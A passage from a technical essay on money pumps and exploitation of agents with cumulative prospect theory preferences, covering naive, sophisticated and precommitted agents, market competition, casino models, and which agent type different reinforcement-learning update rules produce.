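| Agent reaches the node | 3,000 | 3,950 or −50 | 2,900 |
| Value at the start | 880 | 955 | 783 |
| Value at the node | 3,000 | 2,499 | 2,900 |

The agent has lost 50 if it misses the node and 100 if it reaches it. The trader earns 62.50 on average and takes no risk. The trader could charge much more, because the agent would pay up to about 94 for the first swap and, after paying that, up to about 461 for the second. At those prices the trader would earn about 209 on average. However, the trader can do this only once for each chance move and needs a new gamble to repeat it.

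### The same offers to other agents

A sophisticated agent refuses the first swap if it foresees the second offer. It knows that it would swap back at the node, so the first swap leads to a prospect worth 783 instead of 880. If it instead believes that the first swap is final, it buys the gamble to bind itself. When the trader unexpectedly offers to reverse the swap, it accepts and loses as much as the naive agent.

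A precommitted agent accepts the first swap and refuses the second. It pays 50 for an improvement for which it would have paid up to 94. The trader breaks even on average, because the gamble's expected value at the start is 50 more than the sure amount, but the trader has a 0.20 chance of losing 950.

Suppose that the agent can choose freely at the node, as in the original example, and someone sells a device that forces it to gamble. A sophisticated agent would pay up to 94 in advance. If the seller collected the fee only when the gamble won, the agent would pay up to about 615 of the 4,000, because the fee would then never cause a loss. A naive agent would pay nothing because it expects to gamble anyway, and an agent that can already bind itself doesn't need the device.

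However, the device has to withstand later offers to release the agent from it. A sophisticated agent that paid 94 for the device would pay up to 461 at the node to escape it. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) similarly argues that contracts binding a person's later selves work only if no third party undoes them, and that they are risky for someone whose original decision may have been a mistake.

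### Starting from a sure amount

*"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Green, 1987) examined how generally such pumps exist. Economists had often defended expected utility by claiming that anyone who violated the independence axiom could be led to "make book against himself", but apparently nobody had written the argument down. The choice between 3,000 and a chance of 4,000 violates this axiom.

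Green's outsider knows the agent's preferences, can divide a risk into stages, and can offer exchanges between them. Green assumes that preferences are continuous and that the agent always prefers a stochastically dominant prospect, one that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of wealth and a better chance of reaching some. He proves that if these preferences violate independence, the outsider can profit from at least one initial risk without ever losing. The outsider must be able to observe how that risk turns out, which in the example means seeing whether the agent has reached the node. A trader who had to settle the swaps on an independent draw might owe the agent 2,900 and receive nothing, although it would still profit on average over many agents.

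An agent that starts with a sure amount is harder to exploit. Green shows that the outsider can lead it from some starting amount to a dominated prospect only if it sometimes prefers a mixture of two prospects to both of them, which violates quasi-convexity. He therefore concludes that money pumps strongly support quasi-convexity but give only qualified support to independence.

This qualification does not help an agent with CPT preferences, because they violate quasi-convexity as well. Suppose the agent above has a right to $100 for certain, which it counts as a gain. A trader offers a coin toss instead. Tails pays $99, and heads gives the agent a ticket with a 10% chance of $550. The toss is worth

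99 × w(0.55) + 451 × w(0.05) = 46 + 55 = 101,

so the agent accepts. After heads, the ticket is worth 550 × w(0.10), or about 98, and the agent sells it back for $99. It ends with $99 whichever way the coin lands. The trader did not need to observe any risk except its own coin.

A sophisticated agent that foresees the offer to buy back the ticket keeps its $100. A resolute agent accepts the toss and then keeps the ticket, as it planned. It avoids the pump's certain loss of $1, but its gamble pays only $77 on average, much less than the $100 that the sophisticated agent keeps.

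### Does a pump show that the preferences are irrational?

The money pump depends on the agent considering only the outcomes that are still possible when it chooses at the node, a principle known as consequentialism. Hammond used this principle to defend expected utility without involving a trader. An agent that follows consequentialism at every node and also carries out its plans must satisfy independence.

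Lotito traces an early version of the argument to Howard Raiffa's 1968 treatment of the Allais paradox. With probability 0.11, a person gets to choose between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise, the person receives $1 million in one version of the problem and nothing in the other. Before knowing whether they will get to choose, most people prefer the sure million in the first version and the gamble in the second. But the choice itself is the same in both versions, so someone with these preferences who considers only the outcomes still possible will break one of the two plans. A trader can profit by offering the version in which that happens.

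Machina rejects consequentialism for such agents. He argues that a person whose preferences are not linear in probabilities should keep taking into account risks already borne, even if they did not materialize. In the money pump, the agent at the node would still count the 3/4 chance it had of missing the node. It would then rank its options as it did at the start, valuing keeping the gamble at 955 and swapping back at 783, so it would refuse the second offer.

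McClennen's resolute agent also refuses, but only because it has resolved to. It may find the 2,900 more attractive than the gamble and still turn it down. Lotito regards the two solutions as similar but formally different, though a trader who saw only the refusal could not tell them apart.

Both replies refute the claim that every agent with such preferences can lose money for certain, since the pump requires the agent to break its plan. But each has a drawback. Machina's agent needs to know where to start counting past risks, and its preferences do not determine this. If it counts from the start of the example, it gambles, but if it counts from the node, it takes the sure amount. An agent that forgets the earlier risk, or decides that a new problem has begun, is again vulnerable to the pump.

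McClennen's defence requires willpower. At the node, the agent must refuse an offer that it currently values at about 400 more than the gamble, even though nothing stops it from accepting. The experiments by Cubitt and colleagues and by Heimer and colleagues give little reason to expect this from most people, though they do not refute McClennen's claim about what a rational agent could do.

A sophisticated agent with the same preferences can escape the pump without either reply by declining the first trade. The pump is therefore stronger evidence against combining these preferences with poor foresight than against the preferences alone. The sophisticated agent is still worse off for its inconsistency, because it settles for a prospect worth 880 when a plan worth 1,040 exists.

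### How much the trader has to know

Green's outsider knows the agent's preferences exactly, which few traders do. Without that knowledge, the trader in the first example could not be sure the agent would buy the sure amount back, and could lose 950 if the agent did not. But a trader that can bear some risk needs much less information. At any first price between 50 and 94, it earns a profit on average even if the agent never swaps back. The trader also loses nothing when the agent refuses an offer, so it can try several prices and learn from the answers.

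The trader needs to know which exchange to offer first. An agent with linear weighting and the same loss aversion would value the first swap at 700 and its original right at 750, so it would refuse. A firm with many customers could learn from their choices which offers sell, without understanding why.

### Selling a single bad gamble

A trader can also profit from an agent with CPT preferences even if the agent never changes its plans. In *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) study a firm that offers a consumer one gamble. They find that the firm's average profit has no upper limit under conditions that virtually all functional forms in the literature satisfy.

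This can happen with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, including the curvature of v. A bet that wins $70 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses $1 has a CPT value of about 0.20, so the consumer accepts it and loses 29 cents on average. If the firm multiplies both amounts by 1,000, the consumer loses $290 on average but likes the bet even more, because the power function multiplies the values of gains and losses by the same factor. The firm also prefers the larger bet. Azevedo and Gottlieb show that for any lottery there is another that makes both sides better off, so standard models have no equilibrium.

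In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas similarly conclude that a seller with several items can use extreme lotteries to extract arbitrarily high revenue from a CPT buyer.

Unlike a money pump, this sale works equally well on naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents. The buyer does not lose in every outcome and may not want to reverse the purchase before the draw. The trader's profit is unlimited only because the buyer can promise to pay any amount and the value function stays convex for losses of any size. Barberis notes that if people were averse to risk when losses were large, they would refuse such gambles, and a model would not need to impose a maximum loss. Moderately unfair gambles would still be a danger.

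### What competition prevents

In both pumps above, the agent deals with a single trader. If several risk-neutral traders competed, each swap would sell for the difference in average payoffs. The agent would still pay 50 at the start to exchange the sure 3,000 for the gamble. At the node, however, the gamble has an average payoff of 3,200, so traders would give the agent the sure 3,000 plus 200 in exchange for it. The agent would end up 3,150 ahead if it reached the node and 50 behind if it did not. This has the same average payoff as its original right, and it leaves the agent better off than that right would if it reaches the node.

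The agent still ends up worse off by its initial preferences, under which the result is worth 857, less than the 880 it began with. Competition removes the trader's profit but does not stop the agent from changing its mind.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no consumer in competitive equilibrium takes part in a money pump, a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The absence of pumps is therefore not evidence that people have standard preferences. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add transaction costs and find that pumps are then plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later.

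Laibson illustrates the result with a consumer who is impatient in the hyperbolic way and does not know it. The consumer starts with 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption on three successive days:

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Initial endowment | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

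A consumer who deals with a single trader ends up with less to consume on every day. If traders compete, the consumer first trades to even out consumption over the last two days, then reverses that trade and ends up with its original consumption plan.

The theorem requires time-separable preferences, in which total utility is a sum of separate utilities for each period, and the whole-return objective does not have this form. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* confirms that consumers with changing tastes are in general open to money pumps, and proposes a different condition that protects them in markets. In the CPT example, the agent is protected instead by prices that are consistent between the two dates. Trades at such prices cannot lower the market value of what the agent holds, so they cannot leave the agent with a holding that is worse in every outcome, since that holding would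 have a lower market value. But this assumes that consistent prices exist, and by Azevedo and Gottlieb's result, a market with CPT consumers and no limit on losses may have no equilibrium.

An agent protected from money pumps can still end up worse off. In another of Laibson's examples, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and trades in a competitive market. It again ends up with 3, 2 and 1, although its selves on all three days would have preferred the original endowment. This happens whether the consumer is naive or sophisticated, unless it can buy a lasting commitment.

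### Casinos that live on broken plans

Barberis's model of competing casinos and lotteries shows how firms can depend on naive customers even when the firms make no overall profit. Customers have the preferences from his main example and are split equally among the three types. Each customer costs a firm $2 to serve. A casino offers up to five $10 bets and sets the probability of winning each one, while a lottery provider sells a single gamble that a customer could have built from five such bets.

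In equilibrium, sophisticated customers who cannot commit to a plan buy lottery tickets, because they know they would chase losses in a casino. The lottery costs them $2 on average and has a CPT value of 1.78. Casinos attract the other two types with slightly better odds, a winning probability of 0.465 per bet instead of the 0.45 implied by the lottery. The best plan at these odds loses $1.43 on average and has a CPT value of 2.15.

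| Casino customer | Expected loss on entering | Actual average loss | Casino's result after the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | $1.43 | $1.43 | −$0.57 |
| Naive | $1.43 | $2.57 | +$0.57 |

Each bet costs the customer about 70 cents on average. The naive gambler plans to make about two bets but makes about 3.7, and so loses more on average than planned. These extra losses pay for the better odds that the precommitted gambler enjoys. The casino does not have to tell the two gamblers apart or know anyone's preferences in detail, since it posts the same odds for everybody and lets customers decide when to leave.

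Barberis's casino sets prices that depend on customers staying longer than they planned, and it would lose money if they all did what they intended. This distinguishes it from Azevedo and Gottlieb's single gamble. The casino is also not a money pump, because a naive gambler can still leave with a profit. Ebert and Strack showed that a naive gambler can be ruined without any trader adapting its offers, and Barberis's casino doesn't adapt its offers either.

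The model keeps the stake and the number of rounds fixed and limits the lotteries providers may sell. Barberis finds equilibria of this kind for a wide range of the model's parameters. For some preferences, however, naive gamblers do not stay longer on average than precommitted ones, so the casino could not cover its losses this way.

Casinos in the model have no reason to sell their customers' favourite plan as a one-off gamble, because naive customers might buy it. The purchase would in effect bind them to the plan and make them unprofitable. Laibson describes a similar obstacle in banking, where some customers pay unexpected fees that subsidize cheap accounts for everyone else. A rival that explained the fees would gain little, because the customers it educated would do better to stay with the old bank and avoid the fees.

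## Which kind of agent a reinforcement learner becomes

Two reinforcement learners with the same value function, weighting function and reference point can become different types of agent if they learn by different methods. Papers on these methods mostly prove convergence and report scores, so we infer the agent type from the update rule. The type depends on whether the learner passes a whole distribution of returns, a single value, or nothing back from later dates to earlier ones.

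### Scoring whole episodes

A learner that runs entire episodes and uses only their returns does not pass values back from later states to earlier ones. Prashanth and colleagues' learner estimates the CPT value of a policy this way. It runs the policy n times, sorts the returns and gives each one the decision weight for its rank. With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains, the highest of 100 returns gets a weight of w⁺(0.01), or 0.055, if it is a gain. With the same estimate, the learner's guarantee requires almost ten times as many episodes to halve the error.

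To improve the policy, the learner moves all its parameters θ at once, each up or down by a small amount δ in a random direction Δᵢ of +1 or −1. It estimates the CPT value there and at the opposite point, and takes the slope for parameter i to be

[C(θ + δΔ) − C(θ − δΔ)] / (2δΔᵢ).

The learner therefore needs only two estimates, however many parameters there are. Both estimates are biased because w is curved, and dividing by a small δ magnifies the bias, so the learner needs more episodes per estimate as δ shrinks during training. Prashanth and colleagues prove that, with enough episodes, the learner converges to policies that no small change of parameters improves to first order.

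Using too few episodes per estimate can change the type of agent that results. With a single episode, every observed probability is 0 or 1, so the probability weighting function w has no effect and the method maximizes expected utility. This agent has no reason to abandon its plan. With ten episodes, a 1% chance of a gain gets an average weight of 0.018, about a third of the correct 0.055.

In their traffic experiment, Prashanth and colleagues trained controllers for 200 iterations, each with two simulations of 500 steps, then froze the policies and ran each one 100 times for 1,000 steps. They scored each policy by its CPT value, using the delay under fixed-timing lights as the reference point. The fixed-timing lights scored −46.14. The controller trained on the CPT value scored highest, followed by one that used v without probability weighting and one that minimized average delay. This ranking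 shows that the search works, but it does not show that travellers would be happier, because the score was only the CPT value.

Lepel and Barakat replace the random perturbations with a policy gradient. In the ordinary version of this method, the learner makes the actions it took in an episode more likely in proportion to the return R. They prove that the gradient of the CPT value has the same form, with a credit φ(R) in place of R:

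∇J = E[φ(R) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)], where the sum runs over the dates t

and hₜ is the history up to date t. For a gain,

φ(R) = ∫ w⁺′(P(v(R′) > z)) dz, with z running from 0 to v(R),

where R′ is the return of another episode under the same policy. Each slice of value up to v(R) counts in proportion to the slope of w⁺ at the probability of exceeding it. Losses enter through a similar integral with a minus sign. The learner estimates φ from sorted returns.

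The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In simulations on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9, the perturbation method did worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient continued to perform well. Lepel and Barakat's guarantees require the slope of the probability weighting function w to change at a limited rate, which excludes Tversky and Kahneman's version. They suggest cutting off a share ε of probabilities at each end and rescaling the rest. With ε = 0.01, this lowers the weight of a one-in-a-thousand gain from 0.0145 to 0.0035. A learner trained this way may therefore no longer favor the long shots that draw a CPT agent into a casino.

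### Why the frozen policy keeps the first plan

The credit φ depends on the returns of all episodes, including those that never reach the state in question. The earlier choice between a sure 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000 shows the consequence. Suppose v is linear, the weighting parameter is 0.65, and the learner currently gambles half the time at the node. Its credits depend on where its episodes begin:

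| | Episodes begin before the chance move | Episodes begin at the node |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for a return of 3,000 | 1,999 | 3,936 |
| Credit for a return of 4,000 | 2,976 | 4,502 |
| Average credit for gambling | 2,381 | 3,601 |
| The update favours | Gambling | The sure 3,000 |

If episodes begin before the chance move, the learner reaches the node only a quarter of the time. The gradient increases the probability of gambling there, whatever that probability currently is, so training leads to the plan worth 1,040. The end of training fixes this policy, which makes the learner a precommitted agent. It still gambles at the node, although an agent that valued its options there would take the 3,000.

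A policy can carry out a plan only if its inputs distinguish the cases that the plan treats differently. In the earlier game with a compulsory toss for 100 and an optional second toss, the best plan at the median estimates is to stop after a loss and usually continue after a win. A policy whose inputs omit the running total must treat both cases alike. Its best plan is to stop in both, which has a value of −35, compared with −28 for the plan that treats them differently.

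Lepel and Barakat tested the effect of such missing information over 20 runs. The learner first won or lost 1 at random, then chose between a sure 1, an even chance of 3 or nothing, and a sure zero. A policy given the running total did better than one without it when the value function was neither linear nor exponential, but had no advantage when the function was exponential. In most of their other experiments, the network received no explicit record of the past, so the policies it learned may fall short of the best plan.

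Estimation errors also make the learned policy differ from the exact plan. In a one-step problem, the learner chose between a sure 1 and an even chance of 1.5 or nothing, with a weighting function that gave much more weight to the best tenth of outcomes. The best policy takes the sure amount with probability 0.8 and has a value of 1.19, compared with 1.08 for always gambling and 1 for never gambling. Over 100 runs for each batch size, Lepel and Barakat found that the learned probability of taking the sure amount was too low, by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

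### Storing distributions and choosing greedily

An implicit quantile network, introduced by Will Dabney and colleagues in 2018, is a distributional learner that takes a state and a rank τ between 0 and 1 and estimates the τ-quantile of the return for each action. The network encodes the state and the rank separately and multiplies the two codes (Guo, 2022, *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning*). By averaging the quantiles with more weight on some ranks than others, the learner obtains a distorted value for each action and can pick the action with the highest value.

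Let Z(x, a) be the stored return from state x after action a, and C its CPT value. The update makes Z(x, a) match the distribution of

r(x, a) + βZ(x′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest C[Z(x′, a′)].

If the stored distributions stop changing, each one is the true distribution of the return from taking action a now and following the greedy policy afterwards. The greedy action has the highest CPT value, so no change at a single date improves on the policy. This is the condition for an equilibrium policy, except that the reference point differs. Because Z contains only future rewards, the learner measures gains and losses from zero in every state, as if its reference point had just moved to current wealth.

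The learner is therefore a sophisticated agent whose reference point resets at every state. It takes the sure 3,000 at the node, and in the two-toss game it stops whether it has won or lost. If the state includes the running total and the learner adds this total to Z before applying C, its reference point stays fixed, and it bets after a loss and stops after a win.

However, the stored distributions may never stop changing. In Game B, where an agent takes $100 or waits for a possible $550, no constant rule without randomization is an equilibrium. Suppose the learner starts with a certain $100 as the stored return and updates all its distributions exactly at each sweep. Each sweep then performs one step of backward induction from a final date, so taking the money is the greedy action on every fourth sweep and waiting is the greedy action on the others. The learner's behavior after training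 therefore depends on the sweep at which training ended.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) examines greedy selection for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. CVaR is a special case of the CPT value, with a linear value function and a kinked weighting function. A learner can apply it once to the whole return, which gives static CVaR, or separately at each stage, which gives dynamic CVaR. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that dynamic CVaR is time-consistent and has a Bellman equation, while static CVaR is often easier to interpret.

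Lim and Malik show that greedy selection can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither the static nor the dynamic objective. The learner probably misses the static optimum because its update rule discards continuations that look poor from a later state, and the dynamic optimum because the rule passes back a distribution instead of that state's value.

Lim and Malik's remedy gives the learner an extra variable to track through the episode and a new update that has the optimal static policy as a fixed point. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) points out that how this update behaves is generally unknown when the current policy is not optimal. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) notes that Lim and Malik do not prove that the update converges, and that it works only for CVaR. The remedy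 therefore does not turn a greedy learner with a general CPT objective into a precommitted agent.

### Single values and fresh plans

A learner that stores one CPT value per state and uses it as the outcome of the previous step becomes an agent with a nested valuation, and so keeps to its plan.

A system that replans at every step doesn't need to store anything. It simulates possible futures from its current state, finds the plan with the highest CPT value for the whole return, carries out the first action and then replans. If it assumes that it will follow each plan to the end, it is a naive agent. It could become sophisticated by simulating its own later replanning, or resolute by continuing to evaluate plans from the start of the episode.

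The earlier casino with two $10 bets separates most of these learners. The exponent is 0.95, the weighting parameter 0.5 and the loss aversion 1.25, and all of the learners measure from their wealth on entry:

| Learner | At the door | After a loss | After a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores whole episodes | Enters | Leaves | Bets again |
| Stores distributions and chooses greedily | Stays out | Would bet again | Would leave |
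| Stores one value per state | Enters | Bets again | Leaves |
| Replans at every step | Enters | Bets again | Leaves |

The last two learners make the same choices but have different plans before the first bet. The learner that stores one value per state follows its original plan. The one that replans starts with a plan to leave after a loss and bet again after a win, but does not follow it.

The row for whole episodes assumes that training finds the best plan that doesn't randomize. Entering the casino about three times in four would raise the value slightly, from 0.67 to 0.72. But training may find neither plan, because a policy that starts by choosing at random at every decision has a value of −0.9, and the gradient at first makes it less likely to enter. If it stops entering before it has learned when to leave, it will look like a sophisticated agent.

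A learner can also be naive because it updates by one rule and chooses by another. The learning agents of Waldner and colleagues, for example, apply CPT only when they choose. They update as if their next action will be the one with the highest expected payoff, but they choose by CPT value, measured from a reference point that may depend on their past rewards or their opponent's. When the two rules favor different actions, the agents mispredict their own next choice.

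Waldner and colleagues ran these agents for 50,000 steps in simple two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, most pairings settled on mutual defection, but in one, a learning agent cooperated about 10% of the time, which the researchers could not explain. Defection has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so it is weak evidence about an agent's foresight. A clearer test would compare the action assumed in the update with the action the agent takes.

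The scores that Prashanth and colleagues report, and most of those from Lepel and Barakat, cannot replace such a test because they measure how well a policy does from the start of an episode, not whether the learner would choose the same plan again halfway through.

### How changes in training change the type

Episode boundaries determine which outcomes the learner adds together. With the averaged weighting parameter of 0.65, a precommitted gambler enters a casino that offers 25 rounds but refuses one that offers five. If a trainer splits the 25 rounds into five episodes and resets the winnings after each, a learner that evaluates each episode as a whole will stay out of all five. Its preferences are the same, but a five-round episode is too short to produce the rare large gain that makes the 25-round casino attractive.

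Starting some training episodes partway through, a common way to help a learner explore, can also change which plan is best. Suppose some episodes in the 3,000/4,000 example begin at the node, and the policy has to choose the same action there whether an episode starts at the node or reaches it later. If the learner pools all returns into one distribution, gambling remains best until about 90% of episodes begin at the node. If it instead computes a separate CPT value for each starting point and averages them by frequency, the sure amount becomes the better choice once about 27% of episodes begin there.

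Lepel and Barakat pool returns in this way because their objective covers a random initial state. In one of their experiments, the learner starts on a random square in the upper three rows of a four-by-four grid. The policy that maximizes this objective is the best plan for an agent that commits before it knows its starting square. After learning the square, the agent might prefer a different plan.

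Training can also continue after the learner has reached the node. Suppose that all further episodes begin there and that the learner gambles with probability g. The value of its policy is

3,000 × w(1 − 0.2g) + 1,000 × w(0.8g).

This is 3,000 if the learner never gambles, falls to a minimum of about 2,551 at g = 0.88, and rises again to 2,560 if it always gambles. A learner that gambles less than 88% of the time will gradually switch to the sure amount, as a naive agent would. One that gambles more often will drift towards always gambling and appear committed to its original plan, but only because gradual improvement has trapped it at a local optimum.

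Exploration could lead the learner to abandon its plan. In their grid experiments, Lepel and Barakat start with a limit on how strongly the policy can favour one action and relax it over time. If a trainer reimposed such a limit when training resumed, the probability of gambling could fall below 0.88. Whether the learner kept its plan would then depend on the exploration limit, which is unrelated to its preferences.

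### What an observer can predict

An observer may know the learner's stated plan, see only its current state, or meet it after an interruption. Suppose that the interruption clears the running total but leaves the state, the date and the trained parameters as they were:

| Learner | Does the plan made at the start hold? | Needed to predict the next action | After the running total is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
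| Frozen policy trained on whole episodes | Yes | The policy and all its inputs | May act on a false total |
| Greedy on the return still to come | Yes | State and date | No change |
| One stored value per state | Yes | State and date, plus the total if the learner uses it | No change unless it uses the total |
| Replans from a fixed reference point | Not where preferences reverse | State, date and total, and a solution of the remaining problem | Plans as if it had won and lost nothing |

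If a frozen policy randomizes, its plan gives only the probability of each action. The greedy learner's plan holds only if the stored distributions have settled and learning has stopped.

An observer can predict the greedy learner's actions from the current state alone, because that learner ignores past rewards. A learner with a frozen policy might gamble on some visits to a state and stop on others, depending on its running total of rewards, so an observer who sees only the state might mistake this for randomness. The replanning learner departs from its earlier plans, but someone who knows its preferences can predict each action by solving the remaining problem again.

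Interruptions cause the most trouble for the frozen policy. In the two-round casino, the total after one round is always $10 up or $10 down. If a restart sets the total to zero but doesn't reset the clock, the policy is in a state that never occurred in training, and its objective doesn't determine what it will do there. If the restart also resets the clock, the policy enters the casino again. Its plan limited the loss to $10 per episode, but it can lose another $10 after each restart.

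A restart may prevent the replanning learner from chasing a loss. Without one, the learner bets again after losing $10. If a restart sets its total to zero, it values leaving at zero and the remaining bet at −0.8, so it leaves. An observer who did not know about the restart might think the learner had regained its self-control.

An agent's attitudes to risk are not a reliable guide to how it was trained. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* describes an agent that maximizes expected return, with a discount factor of 0.95, and faces a permanent catastrophe if its state drops to zero. It can move up 1 for certain, or take a gamble that moves it up 24 with probability 0.65 and down 30 otherwise. The gamble gains 5.1 on average, but the agent chooses the certain gain in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe. In states far from the catastrophe, a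 loss of 30 reduces the agent's value about 2.23 times as much as a gain of 24 raises it, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for loss aversion.

The agent's attitude to risk reverses when both options move it towards the catastrophe on average. Given a choice between a certain fall of 16 and a gamble that moves it up 30 with probability 0.4 and down 50 otherwise, it gambles in the 16 states nearest the catastrophe, even though the gamble loses more on average. The agent is therefore cautious when its prospects are improving and takes risks when they are declining, as prospect theory predicts.

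An observer can tell an ordinary agent from a precommitted CPT agent by retraining both with a different chance of reaching some state, while leaving what can happen from that state onward unchanged. The ordinary agent's best action there stays the same. In the 3,000/4,000 example, a CPT learner trained on whole episodes gambles if it reaches the node a quarter of the time and takes the sure amount if it always reaches it, provided training finds the best policy. The other CPT learners take the sure 3,000 at the node in both cases, so this test does not identify them. To separate naive from sophisticated learners, an observer can offer a sure payment for staying out of a game. In the first coin example, a naive player refuses the $45 and a sophisticated one accepts it.
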